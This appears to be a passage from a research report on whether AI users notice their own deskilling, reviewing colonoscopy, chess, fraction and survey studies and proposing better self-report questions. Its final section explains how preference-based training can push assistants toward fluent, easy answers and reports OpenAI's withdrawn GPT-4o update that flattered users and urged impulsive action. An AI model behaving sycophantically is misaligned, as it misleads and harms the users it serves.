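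An experiment of this kind could show whether learners notice how AI affects their own learning or merely repeat what they have heard. If people whom AI has helped still report learning less, their ratings reflect a general opinion about AI. If they report learning more, and people whom it has harmed report learning less, both groups are noticing its actual effect. Maier and colleagues' results are slight evidence against a general pessimism about AI, since their AI-only group did not predict lower scores than the group without AI. But people's views of AI could affect how they rate an hour of learning without affecting how many fraction problems they expect to get right.

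## Do people notice when a skill they already had declines?

Someone who starts using AI after years of practice can remember doing the work without it, so she may notice a loss of skill that a trainee would miss. To test this, researchers would have to measure her unaided skill before and after she started using AI, and ask her how she thinks it has changed. Nearly all studies do only one of these.

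### Did doctors get worse at finding growths?

The most discussed measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. They compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after, counting only colonoscopies done with the software off.

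The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

Once the centres had the software, the date of an examination determined whether it was switched on. This randomised patients to examinations with or without the software, but it did not make the study a randomised trial of deskilling. All the doctors worked at centres that had adopted the software, so no comparison group shows how detection would have changed without it.

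Other changes may have contributed to the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Their workload rose from 795 to 1,382 examinations, including the AI-assisted ones. The doctors may have hurried as a result, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the tube, which can strongly affect how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned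 against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The examinations with the software on raise a further doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% earlier, when they had no AI. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, such software raised detection by about 8 points. Either the Polish doctors had lost more skill than the software made up for, or something else, such as different patients or a heavier workload, lowered detection both with and without the software.

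The study's secondary outcomes are weaker evidence against skill loss than Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They find it hard to reconcile genuine skill loss with the lack of a significant fall in those outcomes. But the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. This was almost the same relative drop as in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), so if the doctors were missing more growths, the additional ones were probably less serious.

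Even a real decline in performance might leave ability intact. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A doctor who could search as carefully as ever, but no longer did, would find fewer growths. She could truthfully say she had not lost her skill, although the effect on her patients would be the same as if she had.

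A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed similar software in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms and followed detection rates from January 2021 to December 2023. They analysed 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched on background characteristics. In the examinations without AI, doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% maintained a high rate, and those who had started lower showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal".

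The Japanese result is reassuring about patients, but less so about the software's effect on doctors. Doctors may improve with three years of practice, and AI could have cancelled out some of that improvement, as it did for the junior programmer in the earlier example. Still, a large, general loss of skill is unlikely at that hospital. In the Polish study, detection fell at four centres, and AI is one of several possible causes.

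### Could a doctor have noticed?

Neither study shows whether the doctors noticed any decline. Budzyń and colleagues took their data from endoscopy records and don't report asking the doctors about their own skill. The abstract of the Japanese study doesn't mention asking them either.

The Polish doctors would probably have had trouble noticing their decline. In the three months after the software arrived, the average doctor performed about 34 colonoscopies without it. At the old detection rate, she would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. Chance alone would typically move the number up or down by two or three. Even a doctor who kept a careful tally would therefore have seen nothing unusual, although the combined figures for all 19 doctors show a clear drop.

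A doctor who overlooks an adenoma will learn of it only if someone finds it later. A programmer who has forgotten how to spot security flaws likewise doesn't see the ones he misses.

A doctor who compared her days with the software to her days without it could easily miss a decline in her own skill. At the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. A doctor with those figures would think the software was helping her a little. She might be right, and still not realise that she used to find adenomas more often without AI than she now does with it.

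Some losses are much easier to notice. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An accountant who can't remember the steps of a task will know that something is wrong, but she finds out only when the system is gone. A month earlier, she might have said in a survey that she was quite confident.

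### A month of judging false news

One study repeatedly measured people's unaided performance and also asked them about their abilities. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

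The researchers had removed in advance the items the chatbot got wrong. It persuaded participants who started with a wrong answer to change it in 81% of conversations, and their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average while they had its help.

The most quoted result is a 15.3-point fall in unaided accuracy. It compares the new items at the end of the first session with those at the end of the last, so both tests came straight after a conversation with the chatbot. As Rani and colleagues acknowledge, the fall may partly reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the AI. Accuracy at the start of each session, two weeks after participants had last used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise, so participants may have lost a good deal of skill or none.

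The decline at the end of sessions came almost entirely from fake items. Participants probably hadn't just become more trusting, because that should also have made them better at recognising real news, and they didn't improve at that. But the study had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so participants might have got worse simply because they were bored with the task.

Rani and colleagues asked participants at the first and last sessions whether they felt the AI had taught them to identify true and false information, and why. They sorted participants into five groups by how their answers changed. Eighteen people, or 27%, were sceptical at first but later said they had learned from the AI. One of them complained in the first session that the AI did not cite its sources, but said in the last session that it had taught them to check a story against several credible sites.

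Rani and colleagues treat these 18 people as having reported better skills while their performance declined. That may be true, but the decline they cite is an average for all 67 participants, and the 18 could have done better than the rest. They may also have learned something the test didn't capture. For example, knowing to compare several sources is useful when you read the news, but it helps less when you have to judge a headline and a picture on your own.

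The answers were also hard to interpret. By the last session, one participant, P48, said that the AI had checked the stories and that P48 had been "fairly passive in this process". Rani and colleagues quote this remark twice, first as an example of someone becoming more sceptical of the AI and asserting their independence, and then as an example of someone becoming dependent on it. Both readings are reasonable, because people who notice that they have become passive may be about to change their habits or may have settled into them. We can't tell from the remark which is true of P48, or whether P48 has become worse at spotting fake news.

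Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment, and the researchers made their data public. Comparing how each person's confidence and accuracy changed would be a more direct test of whether people noticed a decline than asking whether the AI had taught them anything.

### Worries, beliefs about colleagues and reports of loss

Far more people have answered questions about skill loss than have been tested for it. Lenharo reports that in a 2026 survey of American health-care workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI.

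These figures measure worry about deskilling, which isn't evidence that deskilling has happened. A physician who worries about losing her skills is predicting a decline, and she may still be as good at her job as ever. Her worry could even protect her skills if it leads her to practise without the software. A physician who has already become careless may not be worried at all.

These figures also don't show whether the physicians worry too much or too little, because the survey measured how many people were worried, while the colonoscopy studies measured how much performance changed. If 77% of the Japanese doctors had shared the Americans' worry, most would have feared a fall in detection that didn't happen over the three years. At the Polish centres, the same level of worry might have been reasonable. To compare worry with loss, researchers would have to ask doctors how far they expect their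 own detection rates to fall, then measure how far the rates actually fall.

People also report on their colleagues, and readers can easily mistake these remarks for reports about the speakers themselves. The interviews with 22 American recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* include both kinds. One junior recruiter was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she never wanted to be unable to do her job without it, which is a worry about the future. Another doubted that recruiters who had entered the profession that year took as many notes in interviews, though he thought they might have a new set of skills instead. He was describing other people, who may never have learned to take notes.

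A recruitment director complained that his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing an item that didn't belong in it. He had seen the mistake himself, so he had better evidence than the recruiter who was guessing about newcomers. But the mistake shows that the team didn't check the guide carefully, and they may still have been able to write a good one themselves.

None of the recruiters quoted on deskilling plainly says that she can no longer do something she used to be able to do. One said she would know much more about the technologies she recruits for if someone trained her in them, instead of having AI write her screening questions. This is closer to never-skilling than to losing a skill. Others were reluctant to read long résumés, which doesn't mean they had forgotten how. One reported gaining a skill, because ChatGPT's explanations had taught her to use a lookup formula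 in Excel by herself.

The interviewers didn't test any of these skills. They also worded their question about deskilling to make admitting it feel normal. That wording may have encouraged people to mention real losses they would otherwise have hidden, but it may also have led them to look for losses that weren't there.

The evidence on software engineers has similar gaps. According to Margondai and colleagues, it is limited to self-reports and to data that companies collect automatically about code. That data can show that programmers' code has changed, but if they had AI help, it can't show what they could write alone. Shen and Tamkin's trial used a package that was new to all participants, so it measured never-skilling, although Lenharo presents it as evidence on whether programmers are losing skills.

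The GoTo survey is more relevant to this question, because the 39% who felt AI was eroding their skills were describing a loss in progress. But it includes no test scores to check their reports against.

### When falling confidence looks like falling skill

Without test scores, a fall in people's confidence cannot be assumed to reflect a fall in their skill. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, while fewer said they could solve difficult problems on their own.

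| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Said they could solve difficult problems alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Said they could check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Correct answers to four set problems, with ChatGPT allowed | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |

Hümmer and colleagues call this "skill erosion" and suggest that using AI for challenging problems speeds it up. Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously describe the results as exploratory and note that only a randomised trial could establish the cause.

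The study's main limitation is that it never measured unaided skill. The four problems ranged from finding 20% of 150 to maximising a profit under several constraints, and participants could use ChatGPT for any of them. Their accuracy barely changed, but this doesn't show that their skills held up, because ChatGPT may have made up for a loss. The problems were also the same in every wave, so anyone who returned might have remembered them.

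Volunteers also joined and left between waves, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. If the newcomers had less mathematical training, average confidence could fall without anyone becoming less confident. The samples are also small. The fall from 90.0% to 72.7% is from 18 of 20 people to 16 of 22. If we treat the two waves as separate samples, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 40 percentage points to a rise of 6.

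Participants also had to decide for themselves what counted as a difficult problem. In the first wave, 32% described the profit problem as complex, and in the third wave, 61% did. The problem was the same in both waves, so either the group had changed or this is another response shift.

Another result from the same study shows why confidence is a poor substitute for a test. Among participants who rated their answer to the profit problem, the share who thought it was correct rose from 64% to 94% between the first and third waves, while accuracy stayed at about half (50.0%, then 46.7%, then 47.8%). Since confidence rose with no sign of growing skill, a fall in confidence would not be good evidence of declining skill either.

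These two trends are compatible if participants became more confident in the answers they got with ChatGPT and less confident in what they could do alone. Someone who compares her work with the AI's every day, like the translator in the earlier example, could feel less capable even if her skills were intact. She could also be right that she has lost some skill, and the survey can't show which is true.

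### Who has measured both?

| Source | Unaided performance over time | What people said about their own skill |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Measured | Nothing reported |
| Okumura and colleagues | Measured | Nothing mentioned in the abstract |
| Rani and colleagues | Measured | Whether the AI had taught them |
| US health-care survey | No test reported | Whether they worried about losing skills |
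| *Resume-ing Control* | Not measured | Fears, habits and some gains |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Not measured, because AI was allowed | Whether they could solve problems alone |

Only Rani and colleagues both tested people's unaided ability repeatedly and asked the same people to assess it, but they didn't ask whether it had declined. The earlier research on pilots and drivers doesn't show whether people notice a decline, because it relied on reports of practice, attention and GPS use. No study here tested experienced workers' unaided skill before and after they adopted AI and also asked them how much it had changed. The common claim that professionals don't notice their own deskilling is therefore plausible but largely untested, and so is the opposite claim that their worries show it is happening.

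Colonoscopy would be a good place to test both. Some hospitals already track each doctor's detection rate, as Zhou says hers does. Before showing doctors their latest figures, a hospital could ask them to estimate their detection rate without AI for this year and last year. It could then compare the change in their estimates with the change in the records.

The comparison would work better for a group than for any one doctor. At the pace of the Polish study, a doctor would perform about 136 colonoscopies a year without AI, and chance alone would typically move her annual detection rate by about four percentage points. A doctor who correctly sensed that she was getting worse could easily have a year in which her recorded rate held steady or rose.

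## Which questions can users answer more accurately?

Users may answer questions about how they used an AI more accurately than questions about how it affected their skills. A programmer who cannot tell whether AI has weakened her skills may still remember whether she tried to fix a bug before pasting the error message into the chat, and she at least knew at the time.

One hint of this comes from a study of computer science students, described in PsyPost's *Frequent AI chatbot use associated with lower grades among computer science students*. Students who reported using chatbots more often scored lower on two programming tests and the final exam, but how helpful they found the chatbots had no significant relationship with their performance. This doesn't show that chatbots lowered anyone's score, since students who struggle with programming may ask for help more often. But a teacher trying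 to find struggling students would have learned more by asking how often they used a chatbot than by asking whether it helped.

### Answers or hints

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants worked on three easy fraction problems alone, then 11 more with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a final three without it. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. On the final three problems, people who had practised with AI got 71% right, compared with 77% for those who had practised alone.

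At the end, Liu and colleagues gave the AI group a multiple-choice question about how they had used the assistant.

| What participants said they did | Number of people | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly got answers | 189 | 65% |
| Got hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% |
| Control group (no AI available) | 277 | 77% |

Answers to one question about behaviour divided people into four groups, one of which did clearly worse than the others. The answers are much less informative about individuals, because group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in final scores.

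The study randomly assigned who had the AI, but participants chose how to use it, so the table doesn't establish that taking answers lowered people's scores by 12 points or that taking hints barely affected them. The 37 people who ignored the AI worked without it, just like the control group, yet scored 12 points higher than that group. The AI can hardly have caused that, so they were probably better at fractions or more willing to work at them. Similarly, the people who took answers may have been the ones who would have made the least effort on the final problems anyway.

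Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the three initial problems. But those were single-step problems such as 3/5 + 1/4, and two of the final three were harder. The initial results therefore could not show much about who would cope with harder problems or keep trying.

Random assignment allows a rough estimate of the loss among people who used the AI. About 12% of the control group would probably have ignored the AI if they had been given it. If they also scored 89%, the rest of the control group must have averaged about 75%. Participants who used the AI averaged 68%, so using it lowered their scores by about 7 percentage points. The data can't show how that loss divides between people who took answers and people who took hints. The estimate also assumes that the 37 were telling the truth, which Liu and colleagues could have checked against the chat logs.

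The question's timing is another weakness. Participants answered it after the final problems, and those who had just skipped all three may have been more willing to admit that they had been taking answers.

Chat logs avoid this difficulty. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), Yi, Xie and colleagues taught 318 university students some game theory or Python and gave about two-thirds of them access to GPT. They read the logs to see what each student had done, then gave everyone an exam without AI. Students who copied answers did little better than the control group. Those who tried problems first, checked the AI's answers or corrected its mistakes scored higher.

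This resembles the pattern in the fraction experiment, so that pattern probably doesn't come only from how people describe themselves. But Yi and colleagues also found that students with more prior knowledge were more likely to use the AI in these active ways. A difference like this makes it risky to treat the gap between answers and hints as an effect of the AI.

### Chess players who knew they were overusing help

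People can also keep relying too much on AI even when they recognise that they do. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained more than 200 chess-club members for 12 weeks on an app they had built. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all players received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity, and feedback after their move. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move.

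INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30%, while the others improved by 64%. Players with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and about 11 times by week 12. Tests several weeks after the training still showed a gap between the groups.

The players seem to have understood the problem. One, quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many also said that pressing the button made their wins less satisfying. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that when the researchers asked players with the button what kind of training they wanted in future, the most popular answer, chosen by 40%, was no tips at all.

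The usual conclusion, that awareness of over-reliance doesn't change behaviour, is probably right, but the players gave these answers in surveys and interviews after the training had ended. Some may not have realised they were relying on the button too much until the last few weeks, or until they lost to someone at the club. To show that players kept pressing it while knowing it hurt them, the researchers would also have had to ask them during the 12 weeks.

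The players were also right only about the direction of the effect. They could not have known that the button had cut their improvement by about half, because none of them could see how she would have played without it. A player could truthfully have said that the app had made her better at chess, since both groups improved more than club members who hadn't used it. The players who wanted no tips would also have given up the automatic alerts, although the group that had only those alerts improved the most.

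An employer who asks staff whether they rely on AI too much could therefore get honest and useful answers, but shouldn't expect those who say yes to cut back on their own.

Motivation was less of a problem in the chess trial than in the fraction experiments. The chess players had chosen to learn the game and could earn bonuses of up to $150, while Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat fee. Glessmer doubts that she would have made much effort if an AI had done a dozen problems for her and then been taken away. If many participants felt the same way, their low scores may reflect a loss of ability less than an unwillingness to do fractions for a few dollars.

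### How well do people know their own AI use?

Other users seem to know much less about their habits than the chess players did. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people use chatbots for personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. They distinguished eight kinds of use. In four of them, the user hands the judgment to the AI ("tell me what to do"), and in the other four, the user asks for help in reaching one ("help me work it out"). Fifty-two people ranked their own uses and then donated their chat histories, about 140,000 messages in total, for a language model to classify.

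Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent kind of use, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. Their mistakes also tended to flatter them. When handing over a judgment was among a person's three most common uses, they left it out of their ranking or put it near the bottom 49% of the time. For uses in which the person worked things out with help, the figure was 19%.

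Some of these people may have understood the categories differently from how the language model applied them. But 92% agreed afterwards that the analysis described their use accurately, and it surprised many of them. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

The chess players had an easier task than chatbot users do, because their button did only one thing and the app's profile pages showed them how many tips they had used. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, code and advice about her sister has no such record in front of her and has to sum up months of conversations from memory.

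People do better when they report on a single recent task. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), 50 students solved 14 Python problems with an AI set up to give bad advice on six of them. Afterwards, they rated how readily they had accepted its suggestions. These ratings correlated at 0.36 with the share of bad advice they had followed. That is slightly better than the average correlation of 0.29 between self-rated and measured ability, although with so few students the true figure could be from about 0.1 to 0.6. How much the students trusted the chatbot predicted their behaviour at least as well (0.44), so asking them directly about over-reliance had no clear advantage.

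Users can answer a simple factual question even more accurately. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes an online survey that ended by asking participants whether they had used AI to fill it out, and promising that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Among workers on the job site MTurk, 38.8% said yes. The researchers had already flagged 89.5% of these people for signs of copying and pasting, so most of the admissions were probably true. These figures don't show how many people used AI but denied it.

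Users find it harder to count their prompts as they use AI more. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) warns that students who used AI heavily had to choose between ranges such as 3–5 and 6–10 prompts well after finishing an assignment. Those students' answers also matter most to anyone worried about deskilling.

### Predicting AI use and the time it saves

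Asking people whether they would use AI doesn't reliably show how often they will use it. In the first of three experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one group looked at small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, and said whether they would rather do each one alone or with AI. They chose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot on the page and used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

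The researchers compared one group's preferences with another group's behaviour. Nobody in the experiment estimated how much they had used AI, though the result is often described as people underestimating their own use. The chatbot was also right below the answer box, so it may have tempted people who would not have opened a new window to add two numbers.

The second experiment asked how long such tasks would take and compared the answers with the times of people who did them.

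| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People's time estimates were almost right for working alone but badly wrong for working with AI, apparently because they overlooked the time spent writing prompts and reading replies. On the easier tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

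People accurately predicted how long tasks would take them without AI, but most adults have done these tasks many times. A programmer who hasn't fixed a bug by herself for a year has much less recent experience on which to base a prediction. People also expected the tasks to take more effort without AI than people who did them without AI reported. A worker who says she would find her job hard without AI may be overestimating the effort in the same way, rather than describing a skill she has lost.

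Using AI didn't correct people's beliefs about it. In the third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more likely to choose it afterwards than people who had done them alone (44.5% against 27.7%). They were also less inclined to agree that the next, easy tasks were faster to do alone, although on average working alone was faster.

### Better ways to ask

People judge their learning more accurately some time after studying than right after it, and psychologists have replicated this with many kinds of material. Hughes and Thomas (2022) explain why in *When Memory and Metamemory Align*. Right after studying, people rely on impressions that soon fade. Later, they try to recall the answer, and whether they succeed is a good clue to how they will do on the test.

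In one set of experiments, volunteers studied 40 word pairs. After 48 hours, they saw the first word of each pair, tried to recall the second, and then estimated their chance of recognising it on a multiple-choice test. People who could recall more of the words were better at judging which ones they would recognise on the test.

If self-ratings become more accurate because users try to recall the answer, waiting won't help much when the answer is still on the screen. A programmer who rereads the chat two days later and then rates her understanding is still judging it with the fix in front of her. If she tries to remember the fix and can't, she will at least know that she didn't learn it.

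Waiting doesn't remove every error, either. People tend to expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print. A meta-analysis of 28 experiments, *Do Delayed Judgments of Learning Reduce Metamemory Illusions*, found that waiting reduced the influence of print size on these judgments but did not eliminate it. Hughes and Thomas measured relative accuracy, which is how well people predict which items they will remember, not how much they overrate themselves overall. Koriat and Bjork's finding that a delay also reduced overconfidence is more relevant to overall overrating.

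The evidence extends beyond word pairs. *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* notes that judgments are generally more accurate if people wait at least a few minutes after studying before making them. But none of the AI experiments described so far compared immediate judgments with delayed ones. Researchers could easily do this by asking half the participants for their judgments on the same day and the other half two days later.

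Researchers have asked AI users to predict their scores on a real test. Ballotti's students and the participants in Maier and colleagues' fraction study predicted how well they would do without help, then took the test. The prediction is in the same units as the result, so anyone can see how far off it was.

Careless wording can spoil this advantage. A questionnaire in *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* asks, "What percentage of the questions about the text will you answer correctly?", but the scale runs from 1 ("very easy") to 101 ("very difficult"). An answer of 70 could mean that the participant expects a good score or that they expect the text to be hard.

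Repeated predictions could also show whether people notice deskilling. Suppose an accountant predicts in January that she will get eight out of ten problems right without AI, and she does. In December, after a year of using an AI assistant, she gets six right without it. She noticed the decline if she predicted six, but not if she predicted eight again. She doesn't have to remember how good she was in January or work out how AI affected her skills, because the researcher has both scores.

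Predictions still can't replace the test. In Maier and colleagues' study, individual predictions were often off by one or two problems out of six. Offering a bonus for accurate estimates didn't remove overconfidence among ChatGPT users, and feedback on how people used an assistant didn't noticeably improve their predictions.

Survey questions can also affect people's scores. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance*, a meta-analysis of 175 experiments, examines how judging your learning right after studying can change what you remember. Researchers should therefore ask people with and without AI the same questions. Otherwise, a difference in their scores might come from the survey.

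Trying to explain how a zip or a flush toilet works made people less sure that they understood it. A user could test her understanding of an AI's solution in the same way, by closing the chat and writing down why the solution works before she rates how well she understands it.

Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because people may just become more modest about everything. In Mattes and Pieschl's study, writing an explanation hardly reduced internet users' overconfidence, but seeing the scoring scheme helped. Users might therefore rate themselves more accurately if they first wrote an explanation and compared it with a list of the points it should contain. None of the AI experiments above used this method.

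Researchers have also asked AI users to rate their confidence in each answer. These ratings were more informative in the fraction study than on the law-school questions, but the tasks were different, so the gap may be unrelated to whether the AI was available.

The same ratings show both how overconfident someone is and whether she can pick out her own mistakes. Suppose a programmer tries to fix ten bugs without AI and is 80% confident about each fix, but only six work. She is overconfident by 20 points, and her ratings don't show which four fixes to check. If she had been 95% confident about each of the six that worked and 57.5% confident about each of the four that didn't, she would be just as overconfident on average, but her lower ratings would identify the four that failed.

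Zell and Krizan found, in research that did not involve AI, that people rate their specific abilities somewhat more accurately than their general abilities. Surveys of AI users include both specific and general questions. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs* (2026), a study of people who write database queries, asked participants how often they had used language models in the past week. It also asked two more general questions, "Do you believe you overuse LLMs?" and "Do you think you are dependent on LLMs?"

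To answer the last two, a participant has to decide how much use is too much, and two people with identical habits could reasonably disagree. The researchers adapted the questions from earlier work in which answers correlated with scores on a longer dependence questionnaire. The correlation shows that people answer consistently, but not that their answers match what they do.

The question about the past week is better, but its options no longer distinguish between heavy users. The top option is "more than 6 times a week", so someone who asks a chatbot one question a day gives the same answer as someone who uses it all day. There is also no option for exactly six times.

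No study in this report asked the same AI users both general and specific questions and checked the answers against their logs or test scores. The results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that even specific questions can get inaccurate answers if people have to sum up several months. Users can probably answer a question about their last five bugs more accurately than one about what they usually do.

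### Weak and improved questions

The questions below are for a programmer who fixes bugs with an AI assistant. None of the improved versions requires her to judge how the AI has affected her skills, which should be measured in a randomised experiment.

| Weak question | Improved question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI eroding your skills? | You are about to get ten bugs to fix without AI. How many will you fix correctly? | Give her the ten bugs, and repeat with similar ones a year later |
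| How much did you learn from today's session? | Two days later, with the chat closed: here is an error like the ones you worked on. Try to recall how to fix it. How likely are you to fix one like it without AI? | Test her on similar errors |
| Do you rely on AI too much? | Think of the last five bugs you fixed with the assistant. For how many did you ask for a fix before trying one yourself? | Compare with the chat log and the history of her code |
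| Do you understand this fix? | Close the chat and write down why the fix works. Compare your explanation with this list of five points. How many did you include? | Have another programmer mark the explanation |
| Are you a confident debugger? | After each bug fixed without AI: how likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that your fix works? | Run the code |
| How much time does AI save you? | Before starting: how many minutes will this bug take with the assistant, and how many without it? | Toss a coin to decide whether she uses it, time the work, and compare averages over many bugs |

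## What happens when assistants are trained on what users like?

AI companies use ratings and choices between answers, known as preference feedback, to train their models and to decide which version to release, so a user who rates an answer may help shape the next version of the assistant. If users mistake an easy session for one that taught them something, their ratings will favour assistants that make things easy, and training may make the next version do this even more.

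### From ratings to a trained model

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual procedure for training an assistant. A company first trains a language model on a very large collection of text, then collects people's judgments of the model's answers. In the simplest version, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

The company uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

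P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a person picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 95% if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) places human feedback at its core. The reward model also scores answers that nobody has rated, so a preference for ready-made solutions to maths problems could affect how the assistant answers programming questions.

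Sharma and colleagues note that companies now train models on both human choices and synthetic examples based on written principles for the model's behaviour, though human feedback still plays a central role.

### A worked example

Suppose a student asks an assistant how to solve an equation. It can give her the full solution or guide her through the problem with questions. Answers vary in how much they help with the task, how much they teach her, and how fluent, or easy, they are.

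Fluency misleads her about how much she has learned, as it seems to have misled the physics students. In this example, her felt learning equals her true learning plus 0.8 times the fluency, and her rating equals the help plus her felt learning. All the numbers are invented.

| | Direct answer | Guided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the task | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| True learning | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fluency | 0.8 | 0.2 |
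| Felt learning | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Rating (help + felt learning) | 1.54 | 1.26 |
| Real value (help + true learning) | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The guided answer is worth more to the student, but she rates the direct one 0.28 higher. If the reward model's scores match these ratings, the direct answer wins σ(0.28), or about 57%, of comparisons. If students could rate the answers by their real value, the guided answer would win about 55% of them.

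Training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. An assistant that only maximised its score would give the direct answer every time. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Under the standard penalty, the best strategy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the assistant started by giving each answer half the time and β is 0.1, it will end up giving the direct answer 94% of the time, or about 16 (e^2.8) times as often as the guided one.

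Collecting more ratings would give the company a more precise estimate of which answer users prefer, but it wouldn't correct the company's mistake about which answer is better for them. With 100 comparisons, the guided answer would still win a majority by luck about 7% of the time. With 10,000, it would practically never win, and the company would know to within about one percentage point what share of users prefer the direct answer.

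The outcome depends on how much fluency misleads people. The direct answer leads by 0.2 on help, trails by 0.4 on true learning, and gains 0.6 times fluency's weight in felt learning, so it gets the higher rating only if that weight is above one third. The direct answer may still be better for someone who needs the solution in five minutes and will never need it again, since that person may care only about the help.

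The example describes never-skilling, because the user learns nothing from the direct answer. For it to describe deskilling, the true learning from the direct answer would have to be negative, because the user would miss a little practice with each use. Fluency could hide that loss in the same way.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

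OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

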